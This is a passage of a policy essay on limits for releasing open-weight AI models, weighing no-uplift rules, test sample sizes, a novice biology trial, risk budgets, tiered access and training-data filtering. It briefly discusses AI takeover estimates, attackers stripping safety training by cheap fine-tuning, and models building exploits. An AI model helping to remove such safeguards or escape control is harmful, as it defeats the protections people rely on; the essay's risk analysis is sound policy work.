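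A model might add nothing to what an expert can already do but help a student a good deal. Or it might help only the expert, if a student couldn't follow its advice. A rule of no uplift for anyone would therefore need a separate test for each kind of attacker.

The result also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose the best existing model succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts at some attack and the new one in 2 per cent. With five attempts, the new model raises the chance of at least one success from about 5 to 10 per cent. With 100 attempts, it raises the chance from about 63 to 87 per cent.

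Someone also has to choose the baseline, which can change the verdict on the same model from "withhold" to "release", and decide whether a gain in one area is enough to forbid publication. DeepSeek separately rates cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). If a gain in any one of these areas were enough, a no-uplift rule would block a model that was slightly stronger in one and weaker in the other three.

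That is the safer reading, since an attacker needs only one dangerous skill, but it produces more false alarms. Suppose a developer runs five independent tests in each of the four areas, and its new model is exactly as capable as the old one in all of them. If each test has a 2.5 per cent chance of wrongly showing a statistically significant increase, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 will show one. If any higher score blocks release, even one that isn't statistically significant, the model will almost never pass.

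### Who would defend a limit of zero?

Hardly anyone defends the rule in exactly this form. Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 that he knew of no AI safety organisation that made opposing open weights a centrepiece of its activism, and asked readers to tell him if he was wrong.

Anthropic has come fairly close to endorsing a no-uplift rule. It did not sign the tech industry's open letter in support of open weights, and instead backed open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", as Astral Codex Ten reports. In September 2026 the company published a report arguing that GLM-5.3 poses a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But Anthropic's wording would exclude a copy of GLM-5.3, which a no-uplift rule would allow because the copy would add no dangerous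 capabilities to those already available.

DeepSeek uses the right comparison, but only to trigger extra scrutiny. According to TechNode, when a model reaches the global frontier in some area of risk, DeepSeek can publish its weights only with documented evidence that the model stays a sufficient margin below the company's red lines.

*Beyond the Binary* would make openness depend on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, as it would under a no-uplift rule, but the proposal has several tiers rather than a single threshold of zero uplift.

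The angriest attack on small tolerances is *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It calls talk of marginal risk "reasonableness-washing" and argues that developers should agree not to build any AI that poses unacceptable risks. This demand goes further than the no-uplift rule, which still compares each model with what others have already done.

These writers and companies supply three reasons for a limit at or near zero, though none of them proposes the rule itself. The simplest is that zero is a bright line. A company that wants to publish can usually persuade itself that a three-point increase isn't meaningful, but it's harder to argue that it is no increase at all. A limit of zero also permits no small increase for later developers to add to, so the cascade can't start if everyone obeys the rule and measures perfectly.

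The third reason is that nobody can reverse a release. Suppose a release has a 90 per cent chance of being harmless and worth 10 units a year for five years, and a 10 per cent chance of doing 300 units of harm instead. Publishing now is worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 300 = 15 units on average. If another year of testing would show which case is true, a harmless model could still be released for the remaining four years, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 40 = 36 units on average. Waiting is therefore better, even though publishing now also has a positive expected value.

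But the example supports delaying the release, not refusing it permanently. Waiting has no benefit if the year of testing produces no useful information, or if a rival publishes an equally harmful model in the meantime.

### How many questions would it take?

Suppose two models each answer about half the questions on some test correctly, and the developer wants to detect a true difference of two percentage points. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing the difference. Those two choices correspond to the figures 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of questions per model:

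n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 9,800

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, the test on which gpt-oss most clearly led its open-weight rivals, has 52. With 52 questions, the margin of error on the difference between two such models is about 19 points either way. (The margin of 14 points given earlier was for one model's score. Comparing two uncertain scores makes the margin wider.)

The calculation treats the two sets of answers as unrelated. If both models answer the same questions, the developer can ignore those that both get right or both get wrong, and so needs far fewer questions. If the models disagree on a fifth of the questions, about 3,900 are enough to detect a two-point difference, and the margin with 52 questions shrinks to 12 points. Even 3,900 is a lot when scientists have to write each question from unpublished laboratory experience.

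Proving a difference of zero is even harder than detecting a difference of two points, because adding questions shrinks the margin of error but never eliminates it. If two models have identical scores on 9,800 unrelated questions each, the true difference could still be about 1.4 points in either direction. With a million questions each, it could still be 0.14 points.

A developer can reliably show that its new model is no better than an existing one only if the new model is clearly worse. If it is truly five points worse, a test with about 1,570 questions per model has an 80 per cent chance of showing that it isn't better. If the two models are exactly equal, the chance of showing that the new one isn't better is 2.5 per cent, however long the test. A strictly enforced no-uplift rule would therefore require developers to stay some distance behind the existing record, and those with the shortest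 tests would have to stay furthest behind.

Test scores are also only a lower estimate of what a model can do, because a more skilled attacker may get more out of it. David Krueger told the parliamentary hearing that tests can show danger but not safety, and that it should not expect any amount of investment to solve this problem soon. Zhang also quotes Anthropic's warning about its closed model Opus 4.6 that clearly ruling out the next level of capability "may soon be difficult or impossible".

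### A trial with 153 novices

Experiments with people measure uplift more directly, but they need even more data. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

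The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus. Four people with the models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed all three, which was not a statistically significant difference. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

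Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could have reduced the chance by about a quarter or more than doubled it. They estimated an 85.5 per cent probability that the models helped at all.

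The people with models also got further. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more of them had reached the step than people without models. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

There is too little evidence here to show that a model provides uplift, and even less to show that it provides none. The same trial could therefore lead to opposite decisions, depending on whether those who want to restrict a model must show uplift or its developer must show there is none.

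A larger trial could settle more. The statistical model estimated a 1.32-fold improvement across the three core tasks combined. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of that size from a success rate of 6.6 per cent, the researchers would have needed about 2,500 people in each group. They had 77 in one group and 76 in the other, and each person spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory.

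The trial also compared models against internet search. A developer deciding whether to publish another open-weight model needs to compare it with the best one already available, and the difference between those two is probably smaller. Hong and colleagues did not make that comparison, and their result for mid-2025 models is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

A written test would not have been a safe substitute either. Zhang describes a March 2026 study by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities in which novices answered questions on biosecurity. Those with models from roughly the same period were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search. The models gave large uplift by that measure, although the researchers in the laboratory couldn't be sure there was any.

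### A margin instead of zero

Drug researchers face a similar problem when they want to show that a cheaper medicine is as good as an existing one. They can't prove it is equally good, so they choose a margin in advance and try to prove that the new drug is worse by less than that. A developer could likewise state a margin for danger in advance, and publish the weights only if the whole 95 per cent interval for the new model's lead fell below it.

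The table shows how many questions each model must answer for the developer to have an 80 per cent chance of passing, if the two models are equally capable and each gets about half the questions right. As before, it treats the two sets of answers as unrelated.

| Stated margin | Questions per model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,200 |
| 0 points | No number is enough |

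A stated margin is a far better standard than "no significant increase", which is easier to pass with a noisy test. Under a stated margin, a noisy test produces a wide interval and the developer fails, so a developer that wants to publish needs good evidence.

But any margin above zero makes the cascade possible again. Suppose the margin is five points and the new model is truly two points better than the best one available. With about 4,400 questions per model, the developer has an 80 per cent chance of proving that the lead is below five points. The new model then becomes the baseline, and the next developer does the same. After ten such releases the score has risen by 20 points, even though every developer has honestly proved that it stayed within the limit.

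Statisticians call the equivalent in medicine "biocreep", in which each new drug is slightly worse than the one it was tested against. A developer can reduce the drift by choosing a smaller margin, but halving the margin requires four times as many questions.

### The least cautious developer under a limit of zero

Even with perfect tests, a developer that ignores the rule still raises the baseline for everyone else, which can suddenly change a careful company's decision. Suppose DeepSeek's policy had been in force in July 2026, and the company had a model that averaged 14 steps on the UK institute's simulated network attack. The open-weight record was then 11 steps, so the model would have needed extra analysis and approval. Once Moonshot published Kimi K3, which averaged 17, DeepSeek's model would have fallen below the strongest open-weight reference in this area, and the company could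 have released it. A no-uplift rule would likewise have forbidden the model before Kimi K3 was published and permitted it afterward.

If one developer kept releasing open-weight models more dangerous than any before, the danger would rise at that developer's pace, even if all the others obeyed the rule. The rule would therefore do little if only a few careful companies adopted it. If every developer obeyed, no open-weight model could ever be more dangerous than the most dangerous one available on the day the rule began. Whether people find the rule ineffective or extreme will depend on which of these cases they picture.

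### What a freeze would take away

The losses from a freeze would depend on whether developers can hold back dangerous skills without holding back useful ones. In biology they may be able to. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which developers removed hazardous material from the training data and the models lost nothing on unrelated tasks. A developer might then publish a much better general model with no more knowledge of virology than the last one, although someone could still give it the missing information later.

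In cybersecurity the two are much harder to separate, because fixing a flaw requires finding it first. Zhang observes that the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make leading models valuable also seem to make them dangerous.

If dangerous skills can't be separated from general ability, the rule would have left open-weight models much further behind closed ones. Suppose everyone had adopted it when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and open-weight models had stopped improving in general ability as well as dangerous ability. By July 2026, the best closed model would have led the best open-weight one by about 23 points on Epoch AI's index, rather than about five. By Epoch AI's rough conversion, the extra 18 points amount to three or four doublings in the length of task a model can complete.

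AI safety researchers would lose some of their best research material. Some of their work requires direct access to a model's weights and internal activity, which an ordinary API doesn't provide. They could still study older open-weight models, but they couldn't study faults that appear only in more capable systems unless a company gave them access.

A no-uplift rule would also hurt defenders. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, which set an open-weight record when it came out, to analyse a break-in it had suffered. If everyone had obeyed such a rule, Z.ai might have had to keep the model private, and the response team would have needed an older model or a commercial service that accepted real attack commands.

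Ordinary customers would lose price competition, among other things. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* says that any company with servers can host a model whose weights are public, so competition among hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) adds that customers can control their own data and avoid depending on a single provider. The letter also concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but the advantages it lists are substantial for a hospital that can't send records elsewhere, or for speakers of a language that no large company supports.

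Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, *Media Monitor* reports. This benefit depends on open-weight models not falling far behind closed ones. A freeze would steadily erode it, because companies could keep improving their closed models.

American supporters of open weights also worry about whose models would replace American ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and argues that the United States should make developing safer ones a national priority. This objection is strong against an American ban on open weights but weaker against a no-uplift rule with a moving baseline, which would let an American company publish a model that equalled the best Chinese one. Such a model might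 win many users if it was also harder to misuse, but it could not be more capable than its Chinese rival.

### The case against precaution

A guest article in AI Frontiers makes the broadest case against holding open models back. It warns of a "digital feudalism" in which workers, small businesses and public agencies have to rent essential tools from a handful of companies. With the weights, auditors can check a model for hidden faults before anyone relies on it, and specialists can adapt it to their field. By August 2025, developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama.

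The argument depends on the standard of evidence. AI Frontiers holds that a regulator should consider the probability and severity of a risk, and also how confident anyone can be in those estimates. It would require confident evidence for restricting models, as for restricting speech, groceries or electricity. On this view, a rule that withholds a model because nobody has proved zero uplift puts the burden of proof on the wrong side.

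AI Frontiers also points out that the model is only one place to stop an attack. Suppliers can refuse to sell dangerous materials, banks can block payments and security companies can repair flaws. Its author accepts that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw, and would let governments require outside testing and a documented decision before release.

AI Frontiers wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but this part of the case is now doubtful for cybersecurity. Kimi K3 has since completed a simulated attack on a company network without human help, and GLM-5.3 has built working exploits for Firefox. Neither result shows that criminals have done serious damage with these models.

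Another objection to the comparison with groceries and electricity is that an open-weight release is hard to reverse. A regulator can usually recall a product or change the rules once evidence of harm appears. With open weights, convincing evidence may arrive only after an attack, when thousands of people already have the files. This objection supports strong testing before release more than a limit of zero uplift, since a developer can test thoroughly and still publish a model that adds a little.

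Astral Codex Ten defends waiting on political grounds. It expects that criminals will first use open-weight models to do limited damage, and that governments will then react quickly, perhaps by banning such models. It argues that AI should make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so early incidents would be a warning. But it acknowledges that nobody might attempt an attack between those two stages, because biological attacks are rare and AI is progressing fast. The first warning could then be a catastrophe, and a ban would stop only models not yet published.

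### A hundred thousand deaths a year

Few people who favour tolerating dangerous releases have put a number on the deaths they expect, but Greenblatt (2025) does so in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* He estimates that publishing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than keeping all such models closed behind strong safeguards. He still thinks publication would probably do more good than harm.

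The estimate is based mainly on pandemics. Greenblatt puts COVID-19's death toll at about 30 million and thinks the open-weight models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". But an added chance of 0.1 per cent a year works out to 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000 from pandemics of that size alone, the added chance would have to be about 0.33 per cent a year, more than three times his figure.

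The two numbers may still be compatible, because a few pandemics could be far worse than COVID-19. If the models also added a 0.02 per cent yearly chance of a pandemic that killed 350 million people, expected deaths would rise by another 70,000 a year. Greenblatt stresses that most of the risk comes from rare, extreme events, but he doesn't show this calculation. He calls the estimate quite uncertain, and it depends heavily on how many competent people want to attempt such an attack.

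Greenblatt's conversion of deaths into money is sound. At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths a year cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, or roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent of world economic output. He doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of publishing the weights, rather than offering the same model as a service, are that large, so he would oppose release if those were the only benefits.

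He changes his mind because of the danger that AI systems will later escape human control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 per cent and the expected loss, from takeover and other causes, at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity, or about 1.6 billion deaths. Open-weight models could reduce this total by helping outside researchers study safety and by showing the public what AI can do. A reduction of one part in 16,000 would offset 100,000 deaths.

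Someone who expects AI to kill 0.1 per cent of humanity, or about 8 million people, would reach a different answer. The models would then have to reduce that toll by more than 1 per cent to make up for a single year's deaths. Greenblatt does not measure how much the models would reduce the toll in either case. He also mentions that open weights could increase the larger danger by helping outsiders build more capable systems, so it is uncertain whether they would lower the toll or raise it.

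He adds that the benefits would be much smaller if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. He also expects that filtering virology out of the training data might cut the risk to a half or a third of what it would otherwise be. He refuses to campaign for such releases, which he calls "a large tax in blood", and says that a company with a stake in the outcome shouldn't decide alone.

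danielms (2026), who also worries mainly about loss of control, reaches a similar position with a simpler argument. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* argues that the urgent task is to stop companies developing ever more powerful AI, and that this doesn't require a ban on open weights. The writer, who works at a company that serves open-weight models, says that current ones are too weak to improve themselves and that the smaller developers lack the computing power to make them do so. This mostly doesn't address misuse, since a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon without being able to improve itself.

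Greenblatt's figure also compares a world with such open-weight models to a world with none, so it mainly applies to the first model to reach that level. If a rival would have published an equal model four months later, the first release would be responsible for about 33,000 expected deaths in total, rather than 100,000 every year. A no-uplift rule would forbid that release but permit a second, identical model, which might add almost no deaths.

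One reader of Greenblatt's post calculated from the record since 1900 that epidemics and pandemics should be expected to kill about 2.4 million people a year at today's population. The estimated 100,000 additional deaths would raise that by about 4 per cent, which a developer could describe as a small increase over the baseline.

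## Which other rules would limit the accumulation?

A no-uplift rule is meant to prevent a cascade by forbidding every increase, but developers can't measure uplift precisely enough to obey it. Other rules allow some increases but limit their total, their pace or the number of people who receive the weights. Five are worth comparing: an absolute ceiling, a small tolerance over a fixed baseline, a yearly budget shared by all developers, a minimum delay behind closed models, and access tiers that narrow as the risk rises.

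### One series of releases under five rules

The earlier series has ten releases a year, each 2 per cent riskier than the last, starting from a risk of 100. If nothing limits the total, the risk reaches 181 after three years. Suppose a developer waits whenever a rule stops its release, and the series resumes from the same point once the rule allows it. Suppose also that a closed model reaches each level of risk four months before an open-weight model. The limits in the table are invented.

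| Rule | Limit | First release it stops | Risk after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ceiling | A risk of 150 | 21st, in the third year | 149 |
| Tolerance over a fixed baseline | 10 per cent above the original 100 | 5th, after six months | 108 |
| Shared yearly budget | 15 points a year for all developers together | 8th, in the tenth month | 143 |
| Minimum delay | Six months after an equally risky closed model | 1st, for two months | 174 |
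| Tiers | Staged access above 120, no release above 150 | 10th, which moves to staged access | 120 to 149 |

The invented limits determine which rule acts first. A ceiling of 105, for example, would stop the third release. Whatever the numbers, a ceiling or a fixed tolerance eventually ends the increase, while a yearly budget or a delay only slows it. Tiers end the increase at about 120 if developers never publish the models they put under staged access, but only slow it if developers eventually publish them all, in which case the risk reaches 149.

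The delay achieves least in this example because closed models already lead by four months, so the rule holds each release back by only two more. After three years, developers have published 28 models instead of 30. If the lead were already six months, which is within the range of recent estimates, the rule would change nothing.

### Ceilings and fixed baselines

The red lines in the framework by Tse and colleagues set a ceiling, and the developer decides whether its model has crossed one of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would take part of that decision away from developers. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he calls for mandatory tests of cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Mandatory tests would set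 a ceiling only if somebody could block a release over a bad result, and Amodei doesn't specify what result would be bad enough.

The main difficulty with any ceiling is choosing its level. If society can bear a risk of 150, the 20 releases below that level do no unacceptable harm. If society can bear only 120, the rule permits 11 releases too many, even though every developer stayed within the limit.

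A ceiling works better than a moving baseline when a developer ignores the rule. If one company publishes a model with a risk of 160, the limit for everyone else stays at 150. But attackers can then use the more dangerous model, so other companies will ask why they should hold back and may press for a higher ceiling. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective and would need China's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

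A tolerance of 10 per cent over a fixed baseline of 100 is arithmetically a ceiling of 110, but people arrive at the number differently. Setting a ceiling means deciding how much danger is tolerable, whereas setting a tolerance requires only a date and a percentage. Those are easier to agree on but may have little to do with how much harm society can withstand. The fixed "pre-AI" baseline in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* could serve as the starting point, though that paper calls for developers to disclose their baseline rather than accept a particular tolerance. OpenAI's own policy similarly uses the tools of 2021 as its reference in biology.

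Such a rule is likely to fail as its baseline becomes outdated. With a baseline of 2023, many models that people have already downloaded would probably exceed a tolerance of 10 per cent, and the rule would forbid new models that were safer than those. Developers would then have a good argument for a more recent date. If the baseline moved every year to the most dangerous model published so far, the rule would become a yearly budget. Four releases would pass each year, and the risk would reach 127 after three years and keep rising.

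### A budget for everyone

An openly adopted budget would at least require people to state how much added risk they accept in total. Williams and colleagues describe the gradual accumulation that a budget would be meant to control, but do not propose one. A regulator or an industry body would set the year's total, subtract the added risk of each release and halt releases once the budget ran out. With 15 points a year, developers in the example could publish seven models in the first year, six in the second and five in the third. The number falls because each 2 per cent increase uses more points as the risk rises.

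Somebody would also have to divide the budget among developers. If the body served them in the order they applied, they would rush to publish in January, which would discourage careful testing. If ten developers each received an equal share of 1.5 points, none would have enough for even the first release, which adds two points, unless another developer sold or gave up its share. An auction would avoid this but favour the richest companies.

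Nobody can reliably measure a step of 2 per cent, either. The body could instead compare the best open-weight models each year with those of the year before, since a rise of 22 per cent is easier to detect. But by the time it learned that releases had exceeded the budget, the weights would be public, and it could only reduce the next year's budget.

A single reckless release that added 30 points would use up two years' allowance. The rule would then stop other developers from adding anything, even though they had not caused the excess. Even if everyone obeyed, the total could reach 250 after ten years, so a budget also needs a ceiling on the total.

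### How Concordia AI and Z.ai would sort models

A tiered rule sets stricter release conditions for more dangerous models. Tse and colleagues worked out a detailed version in November 2026 for open-weight models whose dangerous capabilities approach or match the current frontier. They cover misuse and accidents but leave out loss of control for now, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's weights increases that risk more than offering the same model as a service does.

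A developer considers four factors when deciding how cautious to be. The first is the deployment environment, meaning where people use the model and under what supervision. The same weights could run in a hospital, a bank or an unregulated project, and the developer may never know about any of these uses.

The threat source, meaning who or what could cause harm, comes next. Tse and colleagues distinguish four groups of users, and an open release reaches all of them at once. Ordinary users rely on ready-made tools and published tricks for getting round refusals. Skilled developers can retrain a model on a single machine with public software. Professional teams can retrain it fully and build systems around it. Well-resourced actors have computing power and expertise comparable to the original developer's.

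Enabling capability is what the model makes possible after worst-case fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues pay special attention to bottlenecks, the abilities whose absence currently prevents an attack.

The remaining dimension is societal resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. It includes computer security, public understanding of misinformation, and DNA suppliers' checks on customer orders. The other three dimensions determine how much danger a release creates, and the release crosses the threshold when that danger exceeds what society can absorb.

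Tse and colleagues recommend making this comparison by holistic judgement, without a formula. Outsiders cannot easily check such a judgement, as METR found when OpenAI gave a similar answer about its own thresholds. It is also unclear which country's resilience counts. A country where every DNA supplier screens its orders might stay safe after a release that would endanger another country, but people in both can download the same file. A cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared country in which an attack could start.

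The judgement places a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even if someone strips out the safeguards, so the developer publishes the weights with documentation and collects reports of how people use them. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with further measures. The developer might give access to vetted researchers and auditors, allow particular uses, or host the model while deciding whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the model has crossed a red line and the developer suspends or postpones release. If the developer moves a published model to the red zone, hosting sites, security teams and others have to respond.

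Yellow-zone models are the difficult case for open release because publishing the weights removes the controls that make the risk tolerable and leaves only the safety training. Tse and colleagues report that an attacker may be able to undo that training without collecting harmful examples, because the model can be made to write them. They also warn that durability tests can make safeguards look stronger than they are. So before moving a yellow-zone model to full release, a developer needs evidence that it belongs in the green zone, and a few months of hosted access without incident provide little such evidence.

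Tse and colleagues want developers to repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, design, tools or form of release. This would help limit accumulation by preventing a developer from relying on last year's assessment for a model it has since improved in several small stages.

### Does the limit rise with closed models?

Tse and colleagues allow lighter measures for models well below the closed frontier, namely a simplified evaluation and self-governance by the industry and the user community. They call for standardised tests and shared safety guidance for a model level with the frontier, and for an outside audit and continued monitoring after release for one that exceeds it.

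This does not formally raise the limit, because the red lines still apply, but it could in practice. Suppose closed models are always 30 per cent riskier than the best open-weight models, and developers regard that gap as "well below". Over three years, the open-weight risk rises from 100 to 181 and the closed risk from 130 to 235. All 30 releases qualify for the lighter measures because the proportional gap stays the same. If a model crosses a red line during that time, the only check likely to reveal it is a simplified evaluation. Tse and colleagues call worst-case fine-tuning a necessary step before open release, but it is unclear whether the simplified evaluation would include it. The framework's scope also shifts as models advance, because it covers only models near the current frontier.

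Some movement may be reasonable, because once a capability has been available through closed services for a year, defenders have had time to prepare, and the same model may do less harm than it would have done earlier. But that depends on what defenders did with the year, since a better closed model does not by itself fix the security flaws in a hospital's computers. Developers could avoid the problem by setting a fixed score on dangerous tasks and giving the full evaluation to any model that exceeds it, however far ahead the closed models are.

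The periodic review of cumulative trends is meant to catch what single assessments miss. Tse and colleagues let developers decide how often to do it. The review also needs its own baseline. In the example, yearly reviews against the original level would find increases of 22, 49 and 81 per cent. Yearly reviews against the previous year's level would find 22 per cent each time, and reviewers might conclude that the trend was stable. The review need not lead to a stricter limit, because Tse and colleagues expect that collective safety work could allow thresholds to rise.

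### Tiers with an outside judge

*Beyond the Binary* has a similar structure but gives outsiders a larger part in the decision. It assigns the development of risk thresholds and test methods to national AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity and chemical weapons. Formal international standards would be better, but they take too long to write. Where the evidence is classified, the institutes would work with security agencies to turn it into guidance that others could follow.

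Most models would remain fully open under this proposal. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, developers could let only verified researchers download the weights, as the UK Biobank and the American genetic database dbGaP control access to health data. Others could use the model in a sandbox without holding the weights. The proposal accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, and that most of the world would go without them. The Centre for Future Generations also expects that some weights may eventually go only to verified users.

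An outside judge would remove conflicts of interest like that of Z.ai, which helped write the rules by which it would assess its own releases. Common thresholds would also make companies' decisions more consistent. In mid-2025 Anthropic applied extra protection to its closed model Opus 4 because of possible weapons risks, while DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests. General scores don't prove that R1 was equally dangerous, but no common test existed that could have shown whether it was.

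The proposal gives no numerical thresholds, so developers can't yet use it to decide which release to stop. The safety institutes also have different priorities. Britain's concentrates on the most capable models, while Singapore's appears more interested in particular applications.

Another weakness of verified downloads is that one leak turns them into a full release. If 1,000 researchers hold the weights and each has an independent one in 1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63 per cent. Sandboxes and hosted access avoid this risk because the weights never leave the developer, although someone could still steal them. For a model near the top of the yellow zone, they are therefore much safer than letting researchers download the weights.

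### What the months are for

A delay looks weak in the table because the table counts only the danger from models and holds defences fixed. The case for delay is that defences could improve in the meantime. Astral Codex Ten observes that closed models have been roughly six months ahead of open-weight ones for several years. If the closed models were aligned, meaning that they reliably pursued what people wanted, they could use those six months to warn people about dangerous open-weight models, prepare defences and work out a strategy.

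Scott Alexander makes this argument about an AI takeover, and he adds that nobody yet knows how to align AI. He does not propose a mandatory delay. The argument applies to misuse only if people can finish preparing in time, and whether they can varies greatly from one danger to another.

For cyberattacks, *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes what each stage of a gradual release could achieve. It was written by Thinking Machines, an American developer that publishes open-weight models and sells a service for fine-tuning models on its own computers. Thinking Machines suggests first giving defenders access to the hosted model so they can find and repair flaws. Anthropic did this in Project Glasswing, which let a small group of trusted organisations use Mythos Preview early. Similarly, researchers who find a flaw in software customarily report it privately and give the maker time to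 repair it before they publish.

Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model into better tools. The team that won an American government contest in automated cyber defence had fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws. Safety researchers would get access to the model's internal workings. The public would get a monitored version, which would show how people try to misuse the model before the controls are removed.

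After someone finds a flaw, somebody has to write the fix, distribute it and persuade people to install it. The Firefox attacks that GLM-5.3 built relied on the delay between a fix being published and reaching users' computers. Suppose it takes two months to find the flaws and write the fixes. Suppose also that one organisation in ten never installs them, and that among the rest, half of those still without the fixes install them each month after that.

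| Delay before the weights are public | Time left for installing fixes | Organisations still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% |
| 4 months | 2 months | 33% |
| 6 months | 4 months | 16% |
| 12 months | 10 months | 10% |

In these invented figures, extending a lead from four months to six halves the number of exposed organisations, a much larger benefit than the seven points of risk in the earlier table. Another six months helps less, because most of the organisations still exposed will never install the fix. They need money, staff or new equipment rather than more time.

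In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk, says he would rather developers did not publish dangerous capabilities at all. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, had argued that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, and points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

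Biological attacks are much harder to prepare for in months. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take several years at best. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. Some measures could take effect sooner, such as checks on DNA orders, which Tse and colleagues count as part of resilience. *Beyond the Binary* adds tighter control of laboratory equipment, raw materials and sensitive databases, as well as teams that monitor AI-related incidents and regular exercises to test those teams. Each of these measures requires laws, staff or agreements between countries. A government that began only when a dangerous closed model appeared would probably not finish within six months.

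A fixed delay also gives closed developers some control over when their open-weight rivals can release. If the delay starts when an equally dangerous closed model goes on sale, a company can hold up those rivals by keeping its own model private for longer. If it starts when a few partners get access, as with Mythos, the delay may end before most defenders have had a chance to use the model.

Thinking Machines would widen access only when the evidence supports it, not after a fixed period, so a model might stay at one stage or become safe to publish as defences improve. It doesn't specify what evidence would be enough or how to measure readiness. When it decided to publish the weights of its own models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, it used the more familiar test of whether they would add material risk to that of existing open-weight models. It concluded that this was unlikely after its own evaluations,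 checks by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study. The baseline for that test moves as more models are released, so a developer that supports gradual release can still contribute to a cascade by using it.

### Leaving the dangerous material out

All these rules become easier to follow if developers can improve a model without making it more dangerous. The most promising method is to filter hazardous documents, such as detailed virology papers, out of the training data. A model that is better overall could then stay within a limit on biological risk, and perhaps meet a no-uplift rule for biology.

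Thinking Machines gives a reason to expect this to work. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of particular experimental results, such as which reagent to use and under what conditions, that would be hard for a model to derive from general principles. A sufficiently capable model might still derive them, and Thinking Machines treats this as an open research question.

Casper and colleagues, including O'Brien, review the evidence so far. O'Brien and colleagues greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats by filtering its training data. The filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Models trained this way have resisted thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, while defences added after training have generally failed within several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them.

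Filtering has also failed, and Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss as an example. This fits OpenAI's finding that a model trained on about twice as much biology data did no better. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works when it removes a whole technical field, but works poorly for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as offensive language. Developers rarely publish how much they removed, so it is hard to tell why some attempts succeed and others fail.

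An attacker can get around even a successful filter in two ways. The first is to train the missing knowledge back in. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the right documents may be the harder part, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is. The second is to give the model a textbook or a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given the relevant text. A model that knows the field might search more skilfully than one that doesn't, as human experts do, but Casper and colleagues knew of no test of this in large models. A developer that relies on filtering should therefore test the model after retraining it and with search tools attached.

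Filtering is less promising in cybersecurity, where attack and defence need much the same knowledge. Researchers are also trying to confine chosen abilities to separate modules during training, so that a developer can leave those modules out of the published version. Amodei mentions such work by Anthropic and AE Studio, but Tse and colleagues report that this separation has so far worked only at small scale.

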